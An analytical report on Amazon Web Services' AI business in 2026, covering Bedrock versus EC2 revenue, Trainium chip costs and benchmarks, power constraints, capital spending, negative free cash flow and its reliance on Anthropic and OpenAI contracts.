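AWS's support agent roughly indicates which row is most realistic. Its computing time costs about 9 cents for each dollar of Claude tokens and 35 cents for each dollar of Ergo tokens. In Amazon's own test, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per programming task. If a task also used the eight-processor EC2 machine for an hour, EC2 would earn about 20 cents for each dollar of tokens. If Bedrock kept doubling, agents' tools would therefore probably delay parity by months rather than many years.

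If Amazon books only $30 of every $100 that customers spend on Claude, as in the hypothetical sale described earlier, the support agent's 9 cents of computing per dollar of spending becomes 30 cents per dollar of Bedrock revenue. The effect could be smaller, though, because the agent runs on AgentCore's usual option, and Amazon may well count that computing time as Bedrock revenue since AgentCore carries the Bedrock name. Computing bought through the EC2 option is harder to count that way, since the machines appear on the customer's bill at EC2 prices.

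Cheaper inference would also shift the balance of spending toward EC2. If token prices fell by 80% and the price of ordinary computing stayed the same, the support agent's Claude tokens would cost 1.5 cents per request instead of 7.5. Computing time would then cost 45 cents for each dollar of tokens. Companies would probably run more agents at that price, and each additional agent would need as much processor time as the existing ones.

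## How Amazon's own chips affect the cost of inference

AWS can keep cutting the price of inference only if its own costs also fall. Jassy thinks inference needs to become roughly ten times cheaper, and he is counting on Trainium for much of that reduction.

### What a token costs to produce

The owner of an AI chip pays for it whether or not anyone is using it. An hour of its time costs a share of the purchase price, plus electricity and a share of the building, network and staff. Dividing by the tokens the chip produces gives

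**cost per million tokens = hourly cost / (millions of tokens per hour when busy × share of time busy)**

The purchase price is a large part of the hourly cost. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip and about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. Jassy told investors in July that AWS's servers last at least five to six years, according to StatementDog. Over five years, the Trainium3 would cost 51 cents an hour at the estimate's midpoint of $22,500, and the GB200 would cost $1.21. Electricity would add 8 cents an hour to either figure, assuming that a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt and that power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

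But a cheap chip doesn't necessarily produce cheap tokens. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* describes an Nvidia system that cost nearly twice as much per chip-hour as its competitors but did up to 28 times as much work as one of them. At best, its tokens cost a fifteenth as much.

Chip makers therefore advertise *price-performance*, the amount of work a chip does per dollar. Suppose one chip costs $1 an hour and produces 5 million tokens an hour when busy. Another costs the same and produces 6.5 million, so its price-performance is 30% better. If both are equally busy, each token from the better chip costs 1/1.3 as much, or 23% less.

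| | Tokens produced per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First chip, busy 80% of the time | 4.0 million | $0.250 |
| Better chip, busy 80% of the time | 5.2 million | $0.192 |
| Better chip, busy 60% of the time | 3.9 million | $0.256 |

The better chip loses its advantage if it is busy less than about 62% of the time. That could easily happen to a new chip that few customers have adapted their software to. AWS is partly protected from this on Bedrock because it chooses which machine runs each request and can send requests to its Trainium chips first.

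### Why memory speed matters so much

A model contains billions of numbers, called *weights*, that its developer set during training. To write one token, a chip has to read the weights from its memory. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, compares this to walking down the street to collect the mail.

Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. A chip that reads 5,000 gigabytes a second can read them all 71 times a second, so a single user gets at most 71 tokens a second. If the chip costs $1 an hour, those tokens cost $3.89 per million. The chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

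AWS can make each token cost much less by serving many users at once. If the chip reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token for each of 40 users, it produces 10.3 million tokens an hour at just under 10 cents per million. The real cost is higher because the chip also has to read its working memory of each user's conversation, and an agent's conversation can be very long.

Doubling this chip's arithmetic speed would barely help, but doubling its memory speed would nearly double its output. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the research group Epoch AI now takes memory and the links between chips into account when it rates hardware for inference.

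The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights fill 550 gigabytes, so AWS has to split the model across several chips, which exchange partial results for every token. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for any one token, which greatly reduces how much data the chips have to read from memory.

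### The chips

Trainium3 can do 2,517 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. That is about twice as fast as Trainium2 but a little over half as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Amazon makes up for this by linking 144 chips in one server, compared with 72 in Nvidia's GB300 system.

The table shows how much each generation adds. The Trainium3 column comes from Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025). The Trainium4 column comes from Haranas's *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026) and 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

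| | Trainium3 against Trainium2 | Trainium4 against Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 4.4 times | 10 times, with 4-bit numbers |
| Memory speed | 3.9 times | 5 times |
| Memory size | – | 2 times |
| Speed of links between chips | 2 times | 2 times |
| Work per watt | 4 times | 2 times |
| Most chips in one linked system | 144 | 1,152 |
| Availability | Since the start of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |

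One Trainium3 chip is only about twice as fast as its predecessor, so the 4.4 figure must be a comparison of whole servers, the newer of which has more than twice as many chips. Memory speed per chip therefore rose less than twofold.

Trainium4 looks like a bigger step. A year ago, AWS was aiming for six times Trainium3's computing speed and four times its memory speed, and it has since raised those targets to ten and five times. 智东西 reports that AI agents helped design the chip by running hundreds of experiments in less than a week, which made one important circuit 30% more efficient. Because generating text depends heavily on memory speed, the gain in memory speed is a better guide to inference than the gain in computing speed. The effect on cost also depends on what each chip costs to make and run, which AWS didn't include in its announcement.

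Amazon has also designed a chip with fast built-in memory just for generating answers. Trainium3SR pairs this chip with Trainium3, which processes the prompt. Dotson reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair, which is probably the hardware behind Ergo's Turbo mode. Built-in memory takes up a lot of room on a chip, so a large model needs many chips. Trainium3SR may therefore make answers faster without making them cheaper. It is still in limited preview.

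Graviton5, the latest version of Amazon's general-purpose processor, has 192 cores and is 25% faster than the previous version, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of an AWS keynote. Jassy said Graviton's price-performance is 30% to 40% better than that of other processors. Customers mostly rent Graviton through EC2, so its success helps EC2 more than Bedrock.

AWS still buys many chips from other companies. In the year to April 2026, it took delivery of more than 2.1 million AI chips. Amazon (2026) says only that "more than half" were Trainium, so the share may be just over half. Garman said in December that AWS would add 2 million Nvidia chips over two years. AWS also plans to offer very fast inference through Bedrock on hardware from Cerebras, a maker of unusually large AI chips. Trainium4 will support Nvidia's technology for linking chips, according to Nvidia, and Amazon expects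 this to let both companies' chips share the same kind of rack.

### Amazon's claims and an outside test

On the April 2026 call, according to MarketBeat, Jassy said that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells. He said Trainium3 was another 30% to 40% better. Together, those figures would make a token on Trainium3 41% to 45% cheaper than on those GPUs. He didn't name the GPUs or the task, and Nvidia's chips have improved too.

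At 35% per generation, a tenfold cut in cost would take nearly eight generations. But AWS can also save money by getting more out of the chips it already has. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, said on the same call that during 2025 AWS had quadrupled the number of tokens Trainium2 could process. Since the chip was the same, most of the gain presumably came from better software. If the hourly cost didn't change, each token became 75% cheaper, a far bigger saving than Jassy claims for moving from Trainium2 to Trainium3. Another fourfold gain, combined with three more generations of chips, would cut the cost almost tenfold.

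Bedrock benefits directly from these gains because it runs most of its inference on Trainium. Jassy repeated that claim in April, a day after the first of OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached Bedrock, so it reflects almost none of their usage. Amazon gave no percentage, so the share could be anywhere above half.

The best outside check comes from AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis introduced in August 2026. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, describe it as a test of long programming jobs done by agents. It replays real Claude Code sessions, in which the typical request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*.

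EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 system when both ran a 744-billion-weight GLM model. At that ratio, a token would cost 56% less. The headline lead of 4% suggests that the advantage is much smaller in some settings, and the Nvidia system started answering sooner. That delay would matter more when a customer is chatting with the shoe shop than when an agent is working overnight.

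*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) attributes the result partly to Amazon's low hardware costs and partly to the chip's design. The comparison uses the estimated cost of owning the machines. Customers who rent Trainium pay AWS's price, so AWS decides how much of the advantage they get.

Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself, and Faisal describes them as a preview. They don't include Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, which AWS began renting out on 1 December. Garman said Vera Rubin was two and a half times as good at inference as the GB300. If he is right, it would match Trainium3's best result if it cost at most about 10% more to run than the GB300. Trainium3 may already have lost its lead in the tests where it did best, and Trainium4 is at least seven months away.

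### Software

Programmers have had nearly twenty years to get used to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Trainium needs different instructions, and writing them used to be a serious obstacle.

SemiAnalysis's engineers tried Trainium3 for a couple of weeks in October. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, called the experience great but ran into a couple of bugs and found the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They thought Trainium had long been good for inference but less suitable for research, where people keep trying new kinds of model. A month later, Chen, Shan and Gao wrote that software was no longer a huge challenge. Both assessments could be right if the remaining problems mostly affect research.

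Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, had a similar experience. It began moving a model to Trainium in March and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. According to TechSpot, one of Reactor's founders was surprised by how quickly the software was improving. The company still does most of its work on Nvidia chips.

Amazon is trying to make the move to its own chips easier. On the October call, according to 鲍, Jassy said the company had just released TorchNeuron as open-source software. It lets developers run PyTorch programs on Trainium without changing the code. TechSpot adds that programs run this way may not use the chip very efficiently, so large customers such as Anthropic also have a set of tools that is harder to use but gives them full control. Amazon has also agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and staff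 of Decart AI, which makes tools for moving software between chips.

Bedrock's customers avoid this work because AWS adapts a model to Trainium once, and every customer can then use it by sending ordinary text. A shoe shop that rented a Trainium machine through EC2 would have to adapt the model itself or pay someone to do it. Trainium's weaker software is therefore a reason for smaller companies to choose Bedrock over EC2, and Bedrock lets AWS use Trainium chips that those companies wouldn't rent directly.

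### The chip business and its largest customers

Amazon's chip business had a run rate of more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $25 billion in the second. The total includes Graviton, Trainium and Nitro, the hardware that handles networking and security for every EC2 machine, so some of the revenue comes from customers who have never used an AI model.

Jassy said in April that the chip business's run rate would be $50 billion if it sold the chips it made that year to AWS and others. That is higher than the actual run rate because a sale brings in the full price at once, while rent comes in over several years. The figure is useful for comparing the business with Nvidia, but Amazon doesn't have $50 billion of chip revenue.

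Two AI labs have reserved much of the Trainium supply. Anthropic has secured up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts, starting in 2027. These figures are the power the chips need, so seven gigawatts would run seven million chips if each chip and its cooling took one kilowatt.

By April, AWS had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium. If customers spend that over ten years, it comes to $22.5 billion a year, more than twice the cautious estimate of Bedrock's current revenue. But very little of that spending has to go through Bedrock, because the labs can rent the machines directly. Amazon sells its Trainium3 servers under the EC2 name, so it most likely counts those rentals as EC2 revenue.

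The labs' orders also leave fewer chips for Bedrock. Jassy said in April that customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 and much of Trainium4, which was then about 18 months from broad availability. AWS could set aside some of its chips for Bedrock, but it would have to turn away customers willing to sign multiyear contracts.

### Selling chips outside AWS

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium for use in other companies' data centers by the end of 2027. Jassy has become steadily more definite about this. In April he told analysts there was "a good chance" of selling racks of chips within a couple of years, and by October he had a date. Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, overlooks the April remark and treats Jassy's July remarks as the first sign of the plan. TechSpot reports that the first customers will get complete systems, and that sales of Graviton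 could follow.

A company that buys these systems can run its own inference without paying for either EC2 or Bedrock. Selling chips this way also leaves fewer for AWS, unless TSMC, which manufactures them, can make more. Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips and AI models, expects the main challenge to be getting enough supply from TSMC.

DeSantis reports to Jassy rather than to Garman, and Xie and colleagues describe the chip group as having its own profit and loss outside AWS. The group could therefore make large profits from sales that don't help Bedrock. AWS would gain indirectly if more developers learned to use Trainium and improved its software. Outside sales would also let Amazon spread the cost of designing each chip over more units.

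### More revenue or more profit

Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars in capital expenditure each year. He also expects it to add several percentage points to operating margin, compared with running inference on other companies' chips. These savings don't by themselves increase Bedrock's revenue.

In the hypothetical $100 sale described earlier, running the model costs AWS $20. If a better chip cuts that cost by 23%, to $15.40, Amazon's profit rises 46%, from $10 to $14.60, but Bedrock's revenue stays the same. The developers of Claude and GPT appear to set the prices for those models, so Amazon can't easily use its savings to lower them.

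Amazon has more freedom to set prices for Ergo and other open-weight models. If it cut those prices by 23%, customers would have to use 30% more tokens to keep revenue level. Token use on Bedrock grew much faster than that over the past year, but probably more because of better models and the spread of agents than because of price.

Amazon passes some savings on to customers. According to 鲍, customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Graviton and Trainium, an amount equal to about 4% of AWS's revenue. But 鲍 also reports that short-term use of older Trainium machines cost more than it had in the first half of the year, even though Trainium3 was available. A seller has little reason to pass on lower costs when demand exceeds supply.

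During a shortage, efficient chips can also increase Bedrock's revenue by letting AWS serve customers it would otherwise turn away. This helps Bedrock more than EC2. Suppose a chip produces 5 million tokens an hour. AWS can sell those tokens on Bedrock at 40 cents per million, earning $2 an hour, or rent out the chip on EC2 for the same amount. If better software doubles the chip's output, Bedrock earns $4 an hour from it, while EC2 still earns $2 and the renter gets the extra tokens. AWS's fourfold improvement in Trainium2 could have increased Bedrock's revenue substantially in this way.

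The advantage lasts only until the price of tokens falls. If the price halves, Bedrock is back to $2 an hour. Competition makes that likely, since other cloud companies are cutting their costs too. Chen, Shan and Gao found that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, also matched or beat the GB300 on the cost of producing tokens. Google can therefore match many of Amazon's price cuts, and it also has Gemini to sell.

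## Whether Amazon can build and pay for the capacity

Better chips help Bedrock only if AWS has buildings with enough electricity to run them. Jassy told investors in July that AWS couldn't meet all demand in 2026 and probably wouldn't in 2027 either, according to StatementDog's transcript. Amazon is building as fast as it can, and its spending on property and equipment now exceeds the cash its businesses bring in.

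### Chips and electricity

According to Millward, Jassy said on the October call that AWS is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That comes to about 2.25 million chips a year, only about 7% more than the 2.1 million-plus that AWS received in the year to April. Amazon's capital spending grew by about 80% in the year to September, so much of the extra money must be going into more powerful chips, more expensive memory and buildings that haven't opened yet.

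Electricity is the tighter limit. The Stack quotes Jassy as saying in October 2025 that AWS had added 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months, had twice as much power capacity as in 2022 and would double it again by 2027. In July 2026 he said AWS was still on pace to end 2027 with twice its 2025 capacity. Doubling in two years means growing 41% a year, almost the same as the revenue growth he expects from AWS in 2027. To increase revenue another 40% in 2028, AWS would have to keep expanding capacity at that rate or earn more from each megawatt.

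RBN Energy (2026), a research firm that tracks power supply for data centers, calls electricity a key challenge and expects companies to use a mix of natural gas, coal, renewables and nuclear power. Amazon's long-term energy contracts gained about $600 million in value in the second quarter. A contract to buy at a fixed price normally gains value when the market price is expected to rise, so the gain suggests that power is getting more expensive for companies without such contracts.

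Politics could also slow construction. D'Innocenzio reports a backlash against data centers from politicians and residents, and says Amazon has promised to invest more than $1 billion over five years in the communities where it operates them. *Jassy* (Dobler, 2026) reports that in November Amazon's chief executive said halting data center construction would be a historic mistake.

Even so, power alone wouldn't stop Bedrock from catching EC2. In the earlier case, Bedrock doubles every year and catches up after 4.8 years. If revenue per token fell 40% a year, it would then be processing more than 300 times as many tokens as today. AWS would have about five times as much power by then if it kept doubling its power every two years. Suppose AWS's revenue also grew 40% a year and Bedrock's share of the power rose in line with its share of revenue, from about 5% to 30%. Each megawatt would still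 have to process about 11 times as many tokens as today, an improvement of 65% a year. AWS exceeded that rate in 2025, when it quadrupled the tokens Trainium2 could process. But if revenue per token fell 59% a year, tokens per megawatt would have to rise about 140% a year, which would be hard to sustain for nearly five years.

### Who gets the scarce capacity

Jassy said in July that customers had already reserved most of the capacity AWS will add in 2027 and quite a bit of 2028's. AWS now sells most of its AI capacity on contracts of at least five years. By October, he could see the largest deals, of hundreds of megawatts or more, stretching into 2029. He added that AWS was also saving "a fair bit of capacity."

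Some of that may be for Bedrock, whose customers mostly pay by the token and make no advance commitment, so AWS takes a risk when it reserves chips for them. A lab that rents a chip for five years at $2 an hour pays even when the chip is idle. If the same chip is busy 70% of the time on Bedrock, AWS has to earn $2.86 per busy hour to bring in as much, and a competitor's price cut could reduce those earnings at any time.

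AWS still has good reasons to take the risk. A bank that starts by using Claude on Bedrock for a small project may later move its databases to AWS, while a lab that rents a whole data center can bargain hard on price. And if AWS filled its data centers with the labs' work, it would have no room for the ordinary business software that Jassy expects to eventually be the largest source of demand.

A capacity shortage would probably mean slower answers or refused quota increases for Bedrock customers. Those who use Claude could then buy it from Google or Microsoft and keep most of their prompts and tests, since the model is the same. Long contracts protect AWS from losing customers this way, and most of those contracts probably add to EC2's revenue. The shortage therefore favors EC2 over Bedrock until supply catches up with demand.

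### How a data center earns its money back

In July, Jassy divided the spending into data centers and the equipment inside them. AWS starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install servers there, and uses the building for more than 30 years. It buys servers and network equipment only a few months before customers start using them. On average, this equipment pays for itself in just under three years and lasts at least five to six years.

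The amounts in this example are invented but fit his description. AWS spends $30 million on a building over two years and then $100 million on servers. Customers pay $50 million a year to use the servers. Electricity, repairs and staff cost $15 million a year, which leaves $35 million a year.

| Year | Building | Servers | Customers' payments minus running costs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
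| 1 | −$15 million | – | – | −$15 million |
| 2 | −$15 million | – | – | −$30 million |
| 3 | – | −$100 million | $35 million | −$95 million |
| 4 | – | – | $35 million | −$60 million |
| 5 | – | – | $35 million | −$25 million |
| 6 | – | – | $35 million | $10 million |
| 7 | – | – | $35 million | $45 million |
| 8 | – | – | $35 million | $80 million |

AWS recovers the cost of the servers in 2.9 years but doesn't recover the whole investment until the sixth year. If it then replaced the servers at the same cost, the second set would bring in $110 million more than it cost, because the building is already there. Jassy expects each building to house at least five or six sets.

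The profit is sensitive to both prices and the life of the servers:

| Case | Time for servers to pay for themselves | Total when the first servers wear out |
|---|---|---|
| As above, servers last six years | 2.9 years | $80 million |
| Servers last five years | 2.9 years | $45 million |
| Servers last four years | 2.9 years | $10 million |
| Prices 20% lower from the start | 4.0 years | $20 million |
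| Prices fall 10% every year | 3.4 years | $14 million |
| Prices 20% lower, servers last five years | 4.0 years | −$5 million |

A 20% cut in the price of using a server removes three quarters of the profit because the running costs stay the same. But a falling price per token reduces profit less if the server produces more tokens, as Trainium2 did.

Five-year contracts protect AWS from most of these cases. According to Jassy, a signed agreement fixes the price for its whole length, so AWS also can't pass on higher costs to customers who signed before memory became so expensive. Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion because of memory prices, so the extra $20 billion buys little or no extra capacity.

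It is harder to predict how long AI servers will remain worth running. When power is short, an old chip uses electricity that a better one could use. Trainium4 is meant to do twice as much work per watt as Trainium3, so AWS may want to replace chips that still work. This year's higher prices for older Trainium machines suggest that demand is keeping old chips valuable for now.

The example also shows how Amazon can be short of cash even if every data center is profitable. If AWS started one identical data center every year, its cash flow in each year would match the last column of the first table, with an outflow of $95 million in the third year and an inflow of $80 million in the eighth. If each data center were instead 40% larger than the one before, the outflow in the eighth year would be $238 million, and it would keep growing for as long as the expansion continued at that rate. Jassy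 told investors that revenue would grow faster than capital spending "at some point". In this example, that happens only after AWS slows its building.

### Record profit and negative cash flow

Amazon's October results show both sides of this. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier, and accounted for 63% of the company's total. Its operating margin rose from about 34.5% to 38.7%. Meanwhile, Amazon's free cash flow, its cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, turned sharply negative:

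| | Year to September 2025 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $130.7 billion | $168.3 billion |
| Spending on property and equipment | $115.9 billion | $210.7 billion |
| **Free cash flow** | **$14.8 billion** | **−$42.4 billion** |

The spending figures are calculated from the other two rows. Amazon spent $1.25 on property and equipment for every dollar its businesses brought in. Free cash flow also fell quickly. Fortune (2026) reported free cash flow of −$7.6 billion for the 12 months that ended in June, one quarter earlier.

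Profit looks so much better because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life, as a yearly charge called *depreciation*. A $100 million set of servers that lasts five years reduces profit by $20 million a year, though Amazon pays for it at the start. Depreciation on a new building doesn't begin until the building opens.

Much of this year's spending will therefore reduce profit later. If $150 billion of it goes on servers that last five and a half years and $50 billion on buildings that last 30, depreciation will be about $29 billion a year. AWS's operating profit is currently running at $71 billion a year. It can absorb the extra cost if revenue keeps growing as Jassy predicts, but margins would fall if growth stopped while half the new server capacity was unused.

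*亚马逊财报会* (刘, 2026) reports that Amazon's management said on the October call that AI earned less than the traditional cloud business, which would put some pressure on margins. Jassy has said that AI's margins are higher than those of core services were at the same stage. Both statements can be true, since core services have had twenty years to become efficient.

*Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $77.3 billion in the third quarter, when analysts had expected $58.7 billion. 鲍 gives $75.9 billion, probably after subtracting what Amazon received from selling equipment and from incentives. Amazon spent $53.1 billion in the second quarter, so its forecast of about $220 billion for 2026 leaves only about $91 billion for the first and fourth quarters combined. Amazon must either spend much less in the fourth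 quarter than in the third or exceed its forecast.

Jassy expects Amazon to spend "meaningfully more in 2027" but hasn't given a figure. If spending rose to $275 billion and cash from operations grew another 29%, to $217 billion, Amazon would be $58 billion short. If cash from operations grew only 15%, the gap would be about $81 billion.

Amazon can borrow that much, at least for a few years. Its first-quarter filing, Amazon (2026), shows net financing inflows of $52.8 billion and cash of $104.7 billion at the end of March. When an analyst asked in July how Amazon would fund the next couple of years, Olsavsky pointed to the debt it had already issued and said the company had many options.

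Amazon could also slow down if demand fell, since it buys servers only months ahead, but it couldn't easily get out of the commitments it has already made. These totaled $439.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to a table on edgar.tools, including $96.4 billion for leases that hadn't started. Some of these commitments must be for warehouses and other parts of the company. More than half of the total is due after 2030.

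### The backlog and the AI labs

Amazon's main evidence that customers will use the new capacity is its *backlog*, the revenue that customers have committed to by contract but AWS hasn't yet earned. The backlog rose from $496 billion in July to $578 billion in October, which is more than three times AWS's current annual revenue.

The backlog has grown much faster than AWS's construction plans. In July, Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, pointed out that the backlog was two and a half times as large as when Jassy had first promised to double power capacity by the end of 2027. He asked whether AWS would now build more. Jassy replied that AWS had already accounted for the backlog in its spending forecasts.

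The contracts vary in length, which affects how much of the total AWS would earn each year. If customers used up the total evenly over five years, AWS would earn $116 billion a year. Over ten years, it would earn $58 billion a year, less than a third of its present annual revenue.

Anthropic's long-term contract is worth at least $110 billion. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that it began in May 2026 and that the lab has to pay the full amount even if it uses less computing. If the backlog includes nearly all of that money, Anthropic accounts for about 19% of the total, not counting OpenAI's share. By April, customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium alone, and these two labs had reserved much of the supply, so together they could easily account for a third of the backlog. Jassy called the backlog diversified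 in October, according to 鲍, but thousands of smaller customers wouldn't help much if one of the two largest couldn't pay.

For now, Anthropic can probably pay Amazon. Its commitment averages $11 billion a year, and it earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But it has promised its computing suppliers at least $389.9 billion in total, while most of its large customers can leave at any time. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Amazon might be unable to enforce the contract and would have data centers full of chips chosen partly for Anthropic.

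Amazon also owns part of both labs. According to Herrera, it has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. Together that is 30% of what Anthropic must spend on AWS, so Amazon is in effect helping a large customer pay its bills. This is less worrying because Anthropic has revenue of its own. The bigger problem is that a bad year for Anthropic would hurt Amazon's investment, its backlog and Bedrock's sales of Claude all at once.

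So far the investment has been very profitable on paper. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global, warn that Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its investments. That was almost twice its operating profit for the quarter. Amazon can't use these gains to pay for data centers unless it sells shares, which it could do after Anthropic's share offering. At the $2 trillion valuation reported in the Chinese press, Amazon's planned 14.7% stake would be worth about $294 billion, more than Amazon is spending on property and equipment this year. Selling a large part of the stake quickly would push the share price down, but owning it should make it easier for Amazon to borrow.

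### Why Amazon builds instead of renting

AWS could get capacity sooner by renting it from a *neocloud*, a company that specializes in renting out AI chips. Jassy argues against this. On the October call, he said the operating margin on such capacity is "about 3,500 basis points worse" (35 percentage points) than on data centers that a cloud provider leases long term.

At AWS's average margin, $100 of revenue covers $61.30 of costs and leaves $38.70 of profit. If Jassy's figure applied to that average, using a neocloud's capacity would raise the costs by 57%, and the same revenue would leave only $3.70. A difference of that size is plausible, since a neocloud adds its own profit, usually pays more to borrow than Amazon does and mostly buys chips at Nvidia's prices. But Jassy was arguing that Amazon's strategy is better than its competitors', and the true difference must depend on the length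 of the lease and the type of chip.

His comparison also leaves out the customers AWS turns away while it builds. A provider that rents capacity from a neocloud earns little at first but may keep a customer for ten years. Having capacity now matters more for Bedrock than for EC2's big contracts, because an AI lab can reserve space in a data center that opens in 2028, while a shoe shop using Bedrock needs capacity immediately.

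In *How Amazon Plays the Long, Expensive Data Center Game That Neoclouds Can’t*, Vaughan describes visiting an Amazon project in Pennsylvania coal country. She sees large technology companies claiming some of the hardest-to-get sites and power. If power stays scarce, Amazon's early start will be worth more than a better margin, because its competitors won't be able to match its capacity at a reasonable price.

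### How investors reacted

Amazon raised its spending forecast to $220 billion in July, and its shares rose 9% in after-hours trading that day, according to CRN. In October it kept the same forecast, and its shares fell more than 7%, according to Bishop (2026) in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*.

Capital spending was only part of the reason. Herrera also mentioned weak advertising growth and a forecast of holiday-quarter profit below what analysts had predicted. But Wheatley thought investors were more concerned about the effect of the spending on cash flow than about the opportunities it might bring. A week later, Jadeja (2026), in *Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter*, singled out cash flow as the number that had investors questioning Amazon's growth story, even after its highest operating margin ever.

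Wheatley also saw signs that the industry's spending might be peaking. That week Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year slightly, from $175 billion to $170 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept its forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion. Amazon has the largest budget of the three and plans to increase it.

Jassy says AI is the biggest technological change of his lifetime and Amazon has to invest to stay in front. According to 鲍, he told investors that the company could afford it. He also said he had "even more conviction" that AWS would produce far more revenue and free cash flow than Amazon had imagined a couple of years ago.

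The critics are right that investors have to take a lot on trust. Amazon's contracts and rising profits support Jassy's case, but the payback period of just under three years is his own figure, and most of the servers he is buying haven't been running that long. But the critics have no evidence that the new data centers will go unused. Every quarter so far, customers have taken the capacity almost as soon as AWS installed it.

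If investors forced Amazon to spend less, Bedrock would probably suffer first. AWS would still have to deliver the capacity it had promised to Anthropic, OpenAI and other large customers, so it would mostly have to cut unreserved capacity, which Bedrock's pay-by-token customers depend on.
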